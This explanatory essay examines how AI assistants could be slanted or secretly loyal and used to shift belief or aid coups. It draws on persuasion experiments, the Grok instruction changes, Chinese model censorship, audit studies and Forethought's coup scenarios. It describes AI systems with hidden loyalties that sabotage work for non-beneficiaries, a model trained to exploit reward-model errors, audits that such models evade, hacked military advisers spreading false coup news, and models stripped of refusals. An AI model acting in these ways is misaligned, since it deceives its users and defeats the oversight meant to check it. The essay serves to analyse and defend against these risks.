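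In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These are large changes for one short consultation, although the choices were hypothetical and the participants answered to no constituents.

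The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative model talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. This resembles the tram assistant that gives only the facts on one side. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model also made members of both parties more favourable, and the liberal model shifted them no further. This makes it hard to say how an untilted assistant would affect opinion, and so harder to define or prove a tilt.

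Two later experiments tested search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search pages on four debated topics, some with an AI summary at the top. The attitudes, intentions and policy preferences of people who saw a summary ended up closer to its position. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, found that slanted search answers strongly affected views on ranked-choice voting, which many people know little about. Flattering the user had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about the system were less affected, so an assistant's owner probably has most influence over issues that the public hasn't yet thought about.

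### Noticing a tilt, and being warned about it

Most participants in the writing experiments didn't notice the slant. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 10% of the people who probably agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed with it. Only about a fifth of those who probably disagreed thought the assistant had influenced them.

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of those who used a biased model recognised the bias. Their views seemed to shift about as much as those of the people who hadn't recognised it, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

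Results on explicit warnings conflict. In the newer autocomplete experiments, warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that warnings helped in conversations with chatbots. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a short notice that chatbots can be instructed to persuade, and may select their facts, cut persuasion by about 48%. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

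People may find it easier to resist an argument when they can answer back. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people who had read the strongest of its warnings wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more. Autocomplete puts the biased sentence inside the user's own text, so there is no chatbot to argue with. This explanation is untested, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and warnings. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots also usually argued openly against the participant's view, which is much easier to recognise than a subtle choice of facts.

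Warnings during the conversation may work better still. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface pointed out manipulative tactics as the chatbot used them. People who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't. An owner who wanted to manipulate users would not install such a tool, so someone else would have to provide it.

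Warnings about bias also reduce the influence of honest assistants. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct common misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect of the correction by 28%. A politician who dislikes a truthful assistant's answers could use the same accusation to make supporters less likely to believe them.

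### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is xAI's assistant, built into the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation early on 14 May, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It said the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor its answers around the clock.

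A similar change had come to light in February 2025, when users got Grok to reveal its instructions. One line told it to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who controls xAI, of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without asking for approval, and the company removed it.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, which xAI blamed on a software update that had been live for 16 hours. Days later, users of the new Grok 4 saw from the searches displayed in the app that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model did this to match its answers to the company's views, and changed the model's instructions to prevent it.

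People found all four problems quickly, but these were unusually easy to find. Grok posts many of its answers in public, and the May change made it raise the same subject in unrelated conversations. If someone had made Grok slightly more sympathetic to one party on tax policy, nobody would have had an obvious reason to look at its instructions. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how long a careful change would go unnoticed.

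Grok has also treated users differently according to their politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which scripted users asked the same questions and differed only in the political identity they revealed beforehand. On contested issues, Grok adapted its answers to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. The GPT model accommodated users consistently, while Claude refused most of them but engaged more with conservatives, without agreeing with them more. The experiment can't establish whether anyone at these companies chose this behaviour. Users who compared answers with like-minded friends would probably miss it, because they would all get similar answers.

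### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state. The rules are public, but developers decide how to comply, and outsiders have to measure the effect on what the services produce.

Users reported refusals within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025. By February, researchers had begun the systematic audit described in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics and compared its answers with those it gave to a baseline set of questions that didn't mention China. They looked for missing information as well as refusals. In some cases DeepSeek's service returned only an error message.

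Censorship varies between Chinese models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts and did not show R1's strong pattern of censorship. Most of those refusals concerned the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. But a model that rarely refuses can still give one-sided answers, so the low count doesn't show that QwQ is neutral.

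*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere. The Russian assistants GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. Refusals are an imperfect measure of censorship, however, because some were replies that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true.

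Users who get an error message at least know that something is missing, unlike users who get an otherwise accurate answer that leaves out a protest. These audits measured only the models' answers, so experiments would be needed to measure how much the omissions change what users believe.

### Secret loyalties and audits

A secret loyalty would be harder to find than a hidden instruction or a list of forbidden subjects. It is a trained disposition, so there may be no written instruction to find. The assistant could also behave normally almost all the time and favour its beneficiary only in particular situations. No case of such a loyalty in a widely used assistant is publicly known.

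Researchers have built AI models with secret loyalties to test whether auditors would detect them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question the models usually failed to tell them from ordinary ones, though they did better when they knew whom the loyalty served. Checking the training data was more effective. The test models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to frontier systems.

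Audits of AI models have succeeded when auditors had more access. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams examined a model that the company's researchers had trained with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed to find it. All four teams knew that something might be wrong with the model and had time to look for it. A newspaper or an election authority that suspected a company's assistant would usually have only the fourth team's level of access.

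Narrow loyalties are hard to detect from outside. Suppose an untilted assistant puts the case for a policy first in 50% of its answers, and a tilted one does so in 55%. Someone who asks ten questions has almost no chance of noticing. An auditor would need about 800 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and that many are easy to collect. But if the assistant tilts its answers for only 1% of users, and the auditor doesn't know which ones, the average rises to just 50.05%. The auditor would then need nearly 8 million answers for the same chance of detection.

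An owner who biases an assistant's answers therefore has to trade reach against secrecy. A bias that reaches enough people to change public opinion leaves evidence in a very large number of answers. A narrow bias can stay hidden but influences few people, so it is better suited to targeting particular individuals, such as an official or officer who consults an assistant during a coup. Even a widespread bias may go undetected if auditors don't know which subject to test or what the answers would look like without it. Auditors can compare an assistant's answers over time or between kinds of user, but neither comparison would reveal a bias that was there from the start and applied to everyone.

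### Would users leave and staff leak?

An owner's strongest commercial reason not to bias an assistant's answers is that users might leave. Chatbot use seems to depend on trust more than social media use does. The Reuters Institute found that in countries where people trust chatbots more for news, they also use them more for that purpose, and that this relation was much weaker for social media. A company caught manipulating its users could lose some of them to a rival with a similar model.

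But users can't leave over a slant they don't know about, and many might stay even if they knew. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced people's willingness to repeat such a conversation by only about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Some users might welcome the slant. If an assistant agreed with both conservatives and liberals but made each group a little more hostile to the election authority, both groups could keep using it.

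The threat of leaks grows with the number of people who have to cooperate. Training a slant into a model would probably involve several employees, any of whom could talk to a journalist. But according to xAI, one person was able to change Grok's instructions without approval, and the public noticed the effects before the company explained them. Leaks also deter an owner only if exposure would be damaging. In China the law requires political control, so an employee who revealed that a model avoids certain subjects would be confirming a public policy.

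On balance, the objection is strong against crude changes but weak against small, consistent ones. It would be stronger if outsiders tested assistants regularly, or if developers had to publish their instructions and the rules in their model specs. But publishing instructions would not reveal a slant that comes from training.

### Compute, distribution and habit

Biasing an AI assistant takes almost no extra compute and doesn't require a frontier model. Jakesch and colleagues slanted GPT-3 with a sentence or two of instructions, and Fisher and colleagues did much the same with GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than a good open-weight model of 2026.

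Running an assistant for a large population does take compute. Suppose 100 million people each have five conversations a week, and each conversation produces 3,000 tokens. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, generating the text would cost $15 million a week, or nearly $800 million a year. A political party couldn't afford that, but a government or a large technology company could. Either could also rent the computing power or run an open-weight model without owning any chips.

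Persuading people to use the new assistant would be harder. OpenAI's lead over its competitors in the time users spend is much larger than any lead in model quality, which suggests that habit and early fame matter a great deal. Google can put AI summaries on a search page that people already visit, and xAI could offer Grok to people who already used X. A company that owns a phone's operating system could make its own assistant the default. Concentrated compute helps these companies keep serving their users, but their control over belief comes mainly from owning the products where people ask questions.

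A state can gain control of an AI assistant without building one. It can buy the company that owns the assistant, threaten to revoke the company's licence, or set rules for what the assistant's answers may contain, as China has. Any of these could happen even in a country where several companies had equally good models and plenty of chips.

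## How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Premise 5 is that the ability to steer what people believe helps a small group seize power illegitimately. This ability alone does not give a company or government control of a state, because soldiers can still refuse its orders and courts can still rule against it. No AI-enabled coup is known to have happened, so the evidence comes from past coups, past democratic backsliding and reasoning about what AI might change.

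### Exclusive access and loyal AI systems

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy running. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could weaken this dependence through three risk factors: exclusive access, secret loyalties, and what they call singular loyalty, where an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader.

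AI systems loyal to a small group are most dangerous once armies and ministries rely on AI. But a group with exclusive access to frontier AI could use it to seize power even if the state had automated nothing.

Exclusive access also makes loyal systems easier to obtain. A president could ask AI advisers how to get the army to accept systems that obey the president, and whether those systems would support a coup. A chief executive could give new models a secret loyalty that nobody else had the tools to find. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a secretly loyal system could do its best work for one person, deliberately do worse work for everyone else, and give that person's opponents bad advice.

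Some of Forethought's paths to a coup hardly involve belief. A group that hacked an automated army, or secretly built its own drones, would not need to persuade many people. Belief matters more in four other uses of exclusive access:

- winning elections by large majorities through better campaigning,
- spreading disinformation to chosen audiences,
- planning political strategy, such as which alliances to form and how to remove checks on power while seeming not to, and
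- making a coup look certain to succeed.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts, and Forethought is unsure how large that AI's advantage in persuasion and strategy would be. AI had out-argued champion debaters by 2026, but changing a stranger's opinion on one issue is much easier than planning the takeover of a country. Forethought still recommends precautions because a single actor with a large advantage could be very dangerous.

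### An executive coup and a military coup

Two of Forethought's scenarios show how belief could matter. Both are illustrations, without any estimate of how likely they are.

In the executive coup scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new government agency, and gains personal control of a huge AI workforce. His party wins landslides with targeted messages. He uses AI to watch the population and bring court cases against opponents. His AI systems then carry out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and meets no effective opposition.

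In the military coup scenario, the armed forces are still made up of people, but most of them get strategic advice from the same AI system. A few high-ranking officers, the only people allowed to use the most advanced hacking tools, break into that system and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the main government buildings, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

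The executive coup would require far stronger persuasion than experiments have shown. Before the 2024 US election, a conversation with a chatbot moved people's preference between the candidates by only a couple of points, far short of a landslide. The plotters in the military coup need to mislead far fewer people, and only for a few hours, so it wouldn't matter that most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within months. They also need to change only what officers believe about other officers, not anyone's political views.

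### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He rejects two common scholarly views of coups, as battles, which the stronger side wins, and as violent elections, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, and choosing the losing side can be fatal, so each officer tries to work out who will win and avoid opposing them. A regime that most officers dislike can survive for years because each expects the others to defend it. A coup succeeds when officers come to expect the others to abandon it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress has a chance.

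This explains why plotters used to head for the radio station. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the method, which he learned from Singh's book. The plotters broadcast a claim that sounds plausible, for instance that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. They occupy important buildings to make it more credible. When nobody contradicts them, people take the silence as further evidence.

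A meeting can have the same effect. A plotter gathers the top commanders, announces that everyone in the room supports the coup, and waits for objections. Some may have promised support and others may have been vague, but if nobody objects, they all see that nobody has. Singh calls this "making a fact". He builds on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. A public broadcast creates common knowledge in a way that a hundred private letters with the same text do not.

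Coup plotters can claim control before they have it. Singh told WNYC Studios that early announcements of control are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations". He warned journalists against reporting that "the military" has taken over, because during a coup one faction of the military is usually struggling with another. Such bluffs often fail. In Burundi, officers announced while the president was abroad that they had overthrown him. Thousands of people celebrated in the streets, but the president returned and the coup's leader was reportedly arrested.

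Singh based his theory on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Australian Outlook reports that higher-ranking plotters were much more likely to succeed. That fits his theory, because a general, unlike a captain, can call a meeting of the whole command, but it also fits the view of coups as battles, because generals command more troops. The interviews are better evidence for Singh's explanation because they can show what officers were thinking when they chose a side.

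### A worked example

Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 4 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If he puts the chance of success at p, joining is worth:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 80%.

Now suppose a hundred commanders face this choice, and each puts the chance of success at 60%. Joining is worth −1, so they all stay out and the coup collapses. If the plotters instead send them all a false message that most of the army has already joined, and this raises everyone's estimate to 85%, joining is worth 0.25. They all join, even though they like the plotters no better than before. Their joining makes the message true, and the coup succeeds.

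The same message can also stop loyal officers from resisting. Suppose an officer gains 3 by helping to defeat a coup, loses 1 by resisting a coup that succeeds, and gets 0 by doing nothing. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, resisting is worth 3 − 4p to him, so he resists only if p is below 75%. A message that raises his estimate from 60% to 85% would lead him to do nothing, even though he is just as loyal as before. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the military could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

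How much a message should raise an officer's estimate that a coup is succeeding depends on how hard the officer thinks it is to fake. Suppose an officer starts at 60% and thinks the message would arrive in 95% of coups that are succeeding but only 25% of coups that are failing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the officer's estimate should rise to 85%. But if the officer thinks plotters could fake the message in 90% of failing coups, it should rise only to 61%. Being able to forge messages therefore helps a plotter most when officers don't know that anyone can, which is more likely if very few people have the necessary AI.

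The effect of a message also depends on how likely officers already think a coup is to succeed. In a mature democracy, an officer might put the chance at 2%. The more convincing of the two messages would raise this to only 7%, and he would still resist. Some officers may also value their oath more than anything they could gain from a coup, in which case they wouldn't join even one that was certain to succeed. Davidson describes American soldiers as loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too. Singh's theory is therefore more worrying for countries where officers already doubt each other. According to Lawfare, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000.

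### From the radio station to the AI adviser

In the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Edward Luttwak argues that coup plotters now gain little control over information by seizing the radio station. Even a very small country may have a dozen stations, broadcasting of any kind matters less as people turn to social media, and an officer who hears a suspicious announcement can check it on his phone.

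If most of the army consulted the same AI adviser, officers would again depend on a single channel for information. Forethought's military coup scenario depends on this, and on officers trusting the system because it has given them good advice before. An officer who called three colleagues to check a story would hear the same thing from each, because all three had asked the same system. His three confirmations would come from one source, as they would for a voter who reads forty posts by the same operator.

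However, private advice is worse than radio at creating common knowledge. Each officer sees only his own screen and can't be sure what the others have read. He would have to rely on the system for an account of what his colleagues believed. An officer who knew it could have been hacked might refuse to act until he saw troops in the street.

A single false sentence from a trusted system might be enough for this, so plotters wouldn't need a superhuman persuader. They would need an army that relied on one system, and either advanced hacking skills or a secret loyalty already built into that system.

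### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Democratic backsliding takes years rather than hours, and it depends on what voters, judges and legislators do. Peru offers unusually exact evidence of which of these groups a would-be autocrat worries about, because the man who bribed them kept records of the payments.

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, during hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections resumed in 1995, and he won a third term in May 2000 in a vote that many people regarded as rigged. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, supported him by bribing people throughout the state and the media. Montesinos made them sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings so he could threaten anyone who turned against him.

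McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare what he paid between 1998 and 2000 to remove different checks on the government.

| Who took the bribes | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three best documented | More than $3 million |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
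| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because many of their payments are missing from the records. A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical judge or politician. Television accounted for about 85% of the combined total.

Channel 2 signed over control of its news to Montesinos for $500,000 a month. He could review every news programme before it aired, and the channel needed his written approval to mention any candidate for president or Congress. Tabloid newspapers had set prices, such as $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

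McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid most to remove it. The sizes of the bribes are imperfect evidence for this. Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy* quotes McMillan and Zoido's remark that a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a wealthy channel owner. Montesinos also needed only a majority in Congress, so he could choose politicians who would accept smaller bribes, whereas any large channel he left out could have exposed him. The payments show that silence on television was worth at least $3 million a month to him, but the courts may have been worth far more to him than the $250,000 he paid, because the judges may have asked for less than he was willing to pay.

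The end of the regime is further evidence that information mattered. Three and a half months after the election, a television broadcast showed Montesinos paying an opposition politician $15,000 a month to change sides. The government fell, and Fujimori and Montesinos fled the country. But Fujimori was also popular for reasons besides his control of the news. The insurgency had been largely defeated on his watch, and inflation had dropped from 7,540% in 1990 to 10.5% in 1995.

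Montesinos had to bribe each television channel separately, and every deal created another witness. More than 1,400 Peruvians later faced criminal charges over his network. Someone who controlled an AI assistant that most of a country used would need fewer accomplices, although a single leak could expose the whole operation.

### Which checks go first

If control over belief helps leaders to remove other checks, they should go after the media early. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note on improving public understanding, summarises three accounts:

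- Boese and colleagues find that freedom of expression and the freedoms of civil society usually go first.
- Sato and colleagues put the separation of powers first, then the media and free speech, then elections.
- Levitsky and Ziblatt say that leaders capture the courts and law enforcement, then hamper the opposition, then change the constitution and the electoral system.

Fujimori closed Congress six years before the period that McMillan and Zoido studied, which fits Sato and colleagues' order better than Boese and colleagues'. None of the three accounts puts elections first, so leaders seem to weaken the institutions that could expose or block them while they still face voters. But an early attack on the media doesn't prove that the later steps depended on it, because leaders may start with whatever is easiest to attack.

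How much public belief matters also depends on the route to power. The same note cites research by Riedl and colleagues that distinguishes four routes. A strong party can capture the legislature, as in Hungary, Turkey and India, or a populist president can bypass the legislature and appeal directly to voters, as in Venezuela. Both routes need a majority, which is hard to win if people can see that they will be worse off as a result. Where institutions are weak, a president may seize power, as in Tunisia, or elites may divide it among themselves, as in Guatemala. Neither of these routes needs the public's agreement, but belief may still matter indirectly, because judges and legislators are more likely to resist if they expect the public to support them.

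AI could also help with democratic backsliding without manipulating public belief. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor regulation only against opponents. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, as some oil states do now.

### When voters distrust the watchdog

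A leader can make a newspaper or a court useless without closing it, because its warnings about a power grab work only if voters believe them. Shortly before Thailand's general election of January 2001, the country's anti-corruption commission found that Thaksin Shinawatra, a candidate for prime minister, had failed to report some of his assets. He won the election. He called the omission an honest mistake, and his lawyers argued that the commission was biased. Later that year the Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven. Richard Nixon's allies used a similar defence during Watergate, but in a July 1973 poll only 17% of Americans thought the press was just out to get him, and he later resigned.

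A simple model shows how distrust can make even an honest watchdog ineffective. Suppose one in ten of a government's suspicious acts is a real attempt to grab power. An honest watchdog investigates, then criticises the government if the evidence is strong enough. A hostile one criticises it whatever the evidence. Voters can't tell which kind of watchdog they have. They like the government's policies and will remove it only if they think a power grab is more likely than not.

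The table shows how likely voters should think a power grab is after they hear criticism. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Standard used by an honest watchdog | If voters trust it fully | If they see a 10% chance that it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: criticises 90% of power grabs and 30% of innocent acts | 25% | 21% |
| Strict: criticises 50% of power grabs and 1% of innocent acts | 85% | 36% |
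| Very strict: criticises 10% of power grabs and no innocent acts | 100% | 17% |

A trusted watchdog becomes more convincing as it becomes more careful, but when voters have some doubt, more care helps only up to a point. A very strict watchdog speaks so rarely that most criticism comes from hostile watchdogs, and voters who hear criticism should assume a 92% chance that its source is hostile. At this level of distrust, none of the three standards is enough to persuade voters to remove the government.

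Small doubts about a watchdog can be enough to keep a government in power. If voters see a 1% chance that a strict watchdog is hostile to the government, its criticism makes them 74% sure of a power grab. If they see a 10% chance, the same criticism makes them 36% sure, and they keep the government. A leader who controls a popular assistant would therefore not need to make anyone admire him. He could have the assistant say, whenever someone asks about the electoral commission, that critics consider it partisan. The experiment with ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions found that doubts about a source do weaken its influence in practice.

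Oversight can also succeed in the same model with the same doubts. If voters would remove a government after any criticism, the government avoids even innocent acts that look suspicious. Any criticism that still appears is then probably about a real power grab, so voters are right to act on it. Whether oversight succeeds or fails, the outcome sustains itself once people expect it, much as in a coup.

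In the model, a watchdog can exaggerate a suspicious act but can't invent one. Someone who could fabricate convincing recordings might accuse a government that had done nothing suspicious. Avoiding suspicious acts would then protect honest governments less, and voters would have less reason to act on every accusation.

### Whether force matters more than belief

Control over public belief seems to make a small armed force more effective, but not to replace it. A chief executive with a popular AI assistant would still need armed supporters to stage a coup. Luttwak calls a coup a form of politics that "requires guns as an aid to persuasion". In Singh's account, plotters also need some troops, since nobody believes an announcement of victory from people who control nothing. But they may not need many. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other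 forces from intervening.

Automation could strengthen the objection. If robots replaced soldiers and obeyed one commander, he wouldn't have to convince any officers that he was winning. Singh's theory therefore applies best while armies use AI for advice but still rely on people to fight.

After seizing power, plotters also need the cooperation of the rest of society to govern. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which soldiers took power and then met so much discontent that they handed it back to a more democratic government. Plotters who could replace uncooperative officials and workers with AI would need less cooperation.

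### Whether rival AI companies would prevent a coup

Competition between developers offers some protection. If half the commanders in the worked example used a second, honest adviser, they could learn from it that few units had moved, and they would resist. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with one dominant developer, but argues that it is still serious when several are equally good. Executives and officials could still abuse their positions, and an army could still choose to rely on one system. The military-coup scenario has several suppliers, but most officers use the best one.

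Peru is a warning against relying too much on the number of competing companies. Montesinos bribed all five of the country's private broadcasters. The only channel he didn't bribe was Channel N, a cable service that few Peruvians could afford and only tens of thousands watched. Competition raised his costs but didn't stop him, because the broadcasters all faced the same government and the same temptation. Rival AI companies would be a better safeguard if they answered to different governments or had customers who could punish them for giving in.

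### Whether elites are harder to fool

None of the persuasion experiments described earlier tested generals or judges. These people have staff, their own sources of information and long experience of being lied to. They also have a strong interest in noticing a power grab because they would lose from it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that narrow groups such as journalists and supreme court judges are probably more important checks than the public as a whole. But she expects them to need AI to keep up with events and filter the growing amount of information. If so, their expertise would protect them from manipulation less than it does now. However, a court might well forbid its judges to use an outside company's AI assistant.

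Expertise should help most against slow backsliding, where judges and journalists have months to check a claim. It helps much less in the first hours of a coup. A general may know more about his country's politics than he could learn from any chatbot and still not know what a brigade 300 kilometres away has just decided.

In Peru, though, Montesinos mostly didn't need to deceive elites. The judges, politicians and TV channel owners knew what he was doing and took his money, while he kept the public uninformed. A government that can't deceive its elites may still be able to bribe them, and AI could help it find out who would accept a bribe and how much to offer.

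### Whether the capabilities will exist

Both of Forethought's scenarios assume a level of AI skill in political strategy that nobody has yet demonstrated. Progress in this skill is also hard to measure, because researchers can't repeatedly test attempts to take over a legislature the way they can count changed opinions across a thousand conversations. Politics may depend so much on luck, personal trust and secret information that even a brilliant AI adviser would add little.

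Hadshar shares part of this doubt. She says that if AI stopped improving, she would expect power to become moderately concentrated, within historical precedent, and wouldn't be very concerned about the extreme case. Her concern depends on future systems that could do most human work. Anyone who thinks such systems are far off can reasonably give the scenarios less weight.

The military coup requires less of AI than the executive coup but more of institutions, because an army must first come to trust one system. Armies usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar says this makes her more worried, because an army that has adopted little AI has had little practice in checking it, and a crisis could suddenly force it to hurry. The Manhattan Project, for example, took only a few years because the United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

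### Erosion without a plan

All the cases so far involve someone who sets out to seize power. Hadshar thinks a gradual loss of public understanding may deserve more attention than it gets. She and Davidson agree that power grabs, economic change and public understanding all matter, but she gives economic change and public understanding more weight than he does.

She describes a future United States in which elections continue because they no longer affect the decisions that matter most. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Most people have lost their jobs, and they vote for whoever offers the best state payments. A few wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment, and influence public opinion on questions such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

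Parts of this could happen without anyone trying to deceive the public. Technology might change too fast for people to follow. Companies might have stronger reasons to build AI for research or weapons than to build AI that helps citizens understand events. Those with the best systems could anticipate developments that everyone else could only guess at. Anyone who did want to mislead the public would then find it easier.

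Hadshar leaves open whether public understanding will get worse. AI could also make it much easier to check facts and analyse what a government is doing. People may distrust assistants too much to be misled, as many already do when they ask an AI company's product about the company. She replies that people once had similar doubts about the internet but came to believe much of what they read there. She thinks the worst case is an assistant that is slightly biased but too useful to give up.

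If she is right, premise 5 is too narrow, because a small group could end up with most of the power without seizing it. Preventing coups would not be enough, since there would be no single unconstitutional act or order that a soldier or judge could refuse to go along with.

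## Sharing powerful AI or restricting it

If a developer gives a powerful AI system to everyone, more people can misuse it, but if only a few people have it, nobody else has the means to stop them from misusing it. Which danger is greater depends on what the system can do. Instructions for making a deadly virus are just as dangerous when many people have them, so each extra reader adds risk, but an advantage in political strategy shrinks as opponents get the same tools.

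Suppose each organisation with access to a capability has a 1% chance of trying to misuse it. If the capability is a weapon, one attempt is enough to cause a disaster. If it helps an organisation seize power, suppose every other organisation with access has an independent 30% chance of blocking the attempt.

| Organisations with access | Chance that someone uses the weapon | Chance that a power grab succeeds |
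|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.001% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Sharing the weapon always adds danger. Sharing a capability that helps with a power grab makes everyone much safer once ten organisations have it, but the danger is greater with three than with one, because each new organisation might also plot a power grab. The calculation assumes that the organisations act independently. In Peru, Montesinos bribed all five private broadcasters, so having five gave little protection.

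### Access for one, several, everyone or no one

Forethought compares four arrangements for a dangerous capability. It considers the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation to terrorists or foreign adversaries.

Giving only one actor access makes the risk of a coup very high, and Forethought strongly advises against it. Giving everyone access ends that exclusivity but allows proliferation. Forethought thinks developers can make most capabilities public with negligible risk. For the dangerous ones, it prefers giving access to several trusted actors, with more than one of them monitoring how the capabilities are used.

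Banning everyone from using a dangerous AI capability can leave one person with exclusive access to it without outsiders noticing. A developer might train every version of a model to refuse help with designing weapons, but the model could still have the underlying ability. A chief executive who secretly ordered a version without guardrails would then be the only person able to use that ability. Forethought accepts a ban for everyone only if nobody can get around the guardrails.

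Its list of possible trusted actors includes the developer's board and many of its employees, auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties, officials of friendly governments, journalists and academics. These actors should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If a capability is too dangerous to share even with them, they should at least see records of how others use it.

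### Different advice for different capabilities

Forethought is most restrictive about military capabilities, which it wants overseen by several government bodies and not widely shared. It says private companies should research weapons that could enable a coup only under government supervision, and a project inside the government should answer to both the executive and the legislature. Overseers should consider what a factory could make as well as what it makes now, because a plant for general-purpose drones might switch to military ones quickly and discreetly.

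Cyber capabilities should go first to people who secure critical systems, including those of AI developers and the armed forces, and to others later. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos followed roughly this order. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it, so several parties should monitor even defensive work.

Anyone whose AI is much better at AI research than the auditors' AI could give models secret loyalties that the auditors couldn't find. Forethought therefore wants outside auditors and employees from several teams to have the strongest research systems, and no small group to have better models or more compute than the rest. It also wants projects that use a lot of compute to need approval from more people.

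Forethought advises developers to share AI abilities in strategy and persuasion with the public wherever possible. It thinks wide sharing is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that most of these abilities would benefit society. If public release would be too disruptive, it says developers should still give access to their employees and auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

The case for a staged release is weaker for persuasion than for hacking. A hospital that uses early access to a model to fix a flaw in its software is still protected from that flaw when attackers get the model a few months later. No comparable fix protects voters from persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings given just before the conversation roughly halved the persuasive effect, but no study has shown that a warning protects people for months. Delaying the release of a persuasive model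 would give insiders a period of exclusive use without doing much to prepare the public.

### A campaigner with a small open model

Sharing persuasive AI widely also gives it to people who will misuse it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a reward model made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A campaigner who wanted to stir up hatred could copy this method and retrain the small model to never refuse a request.

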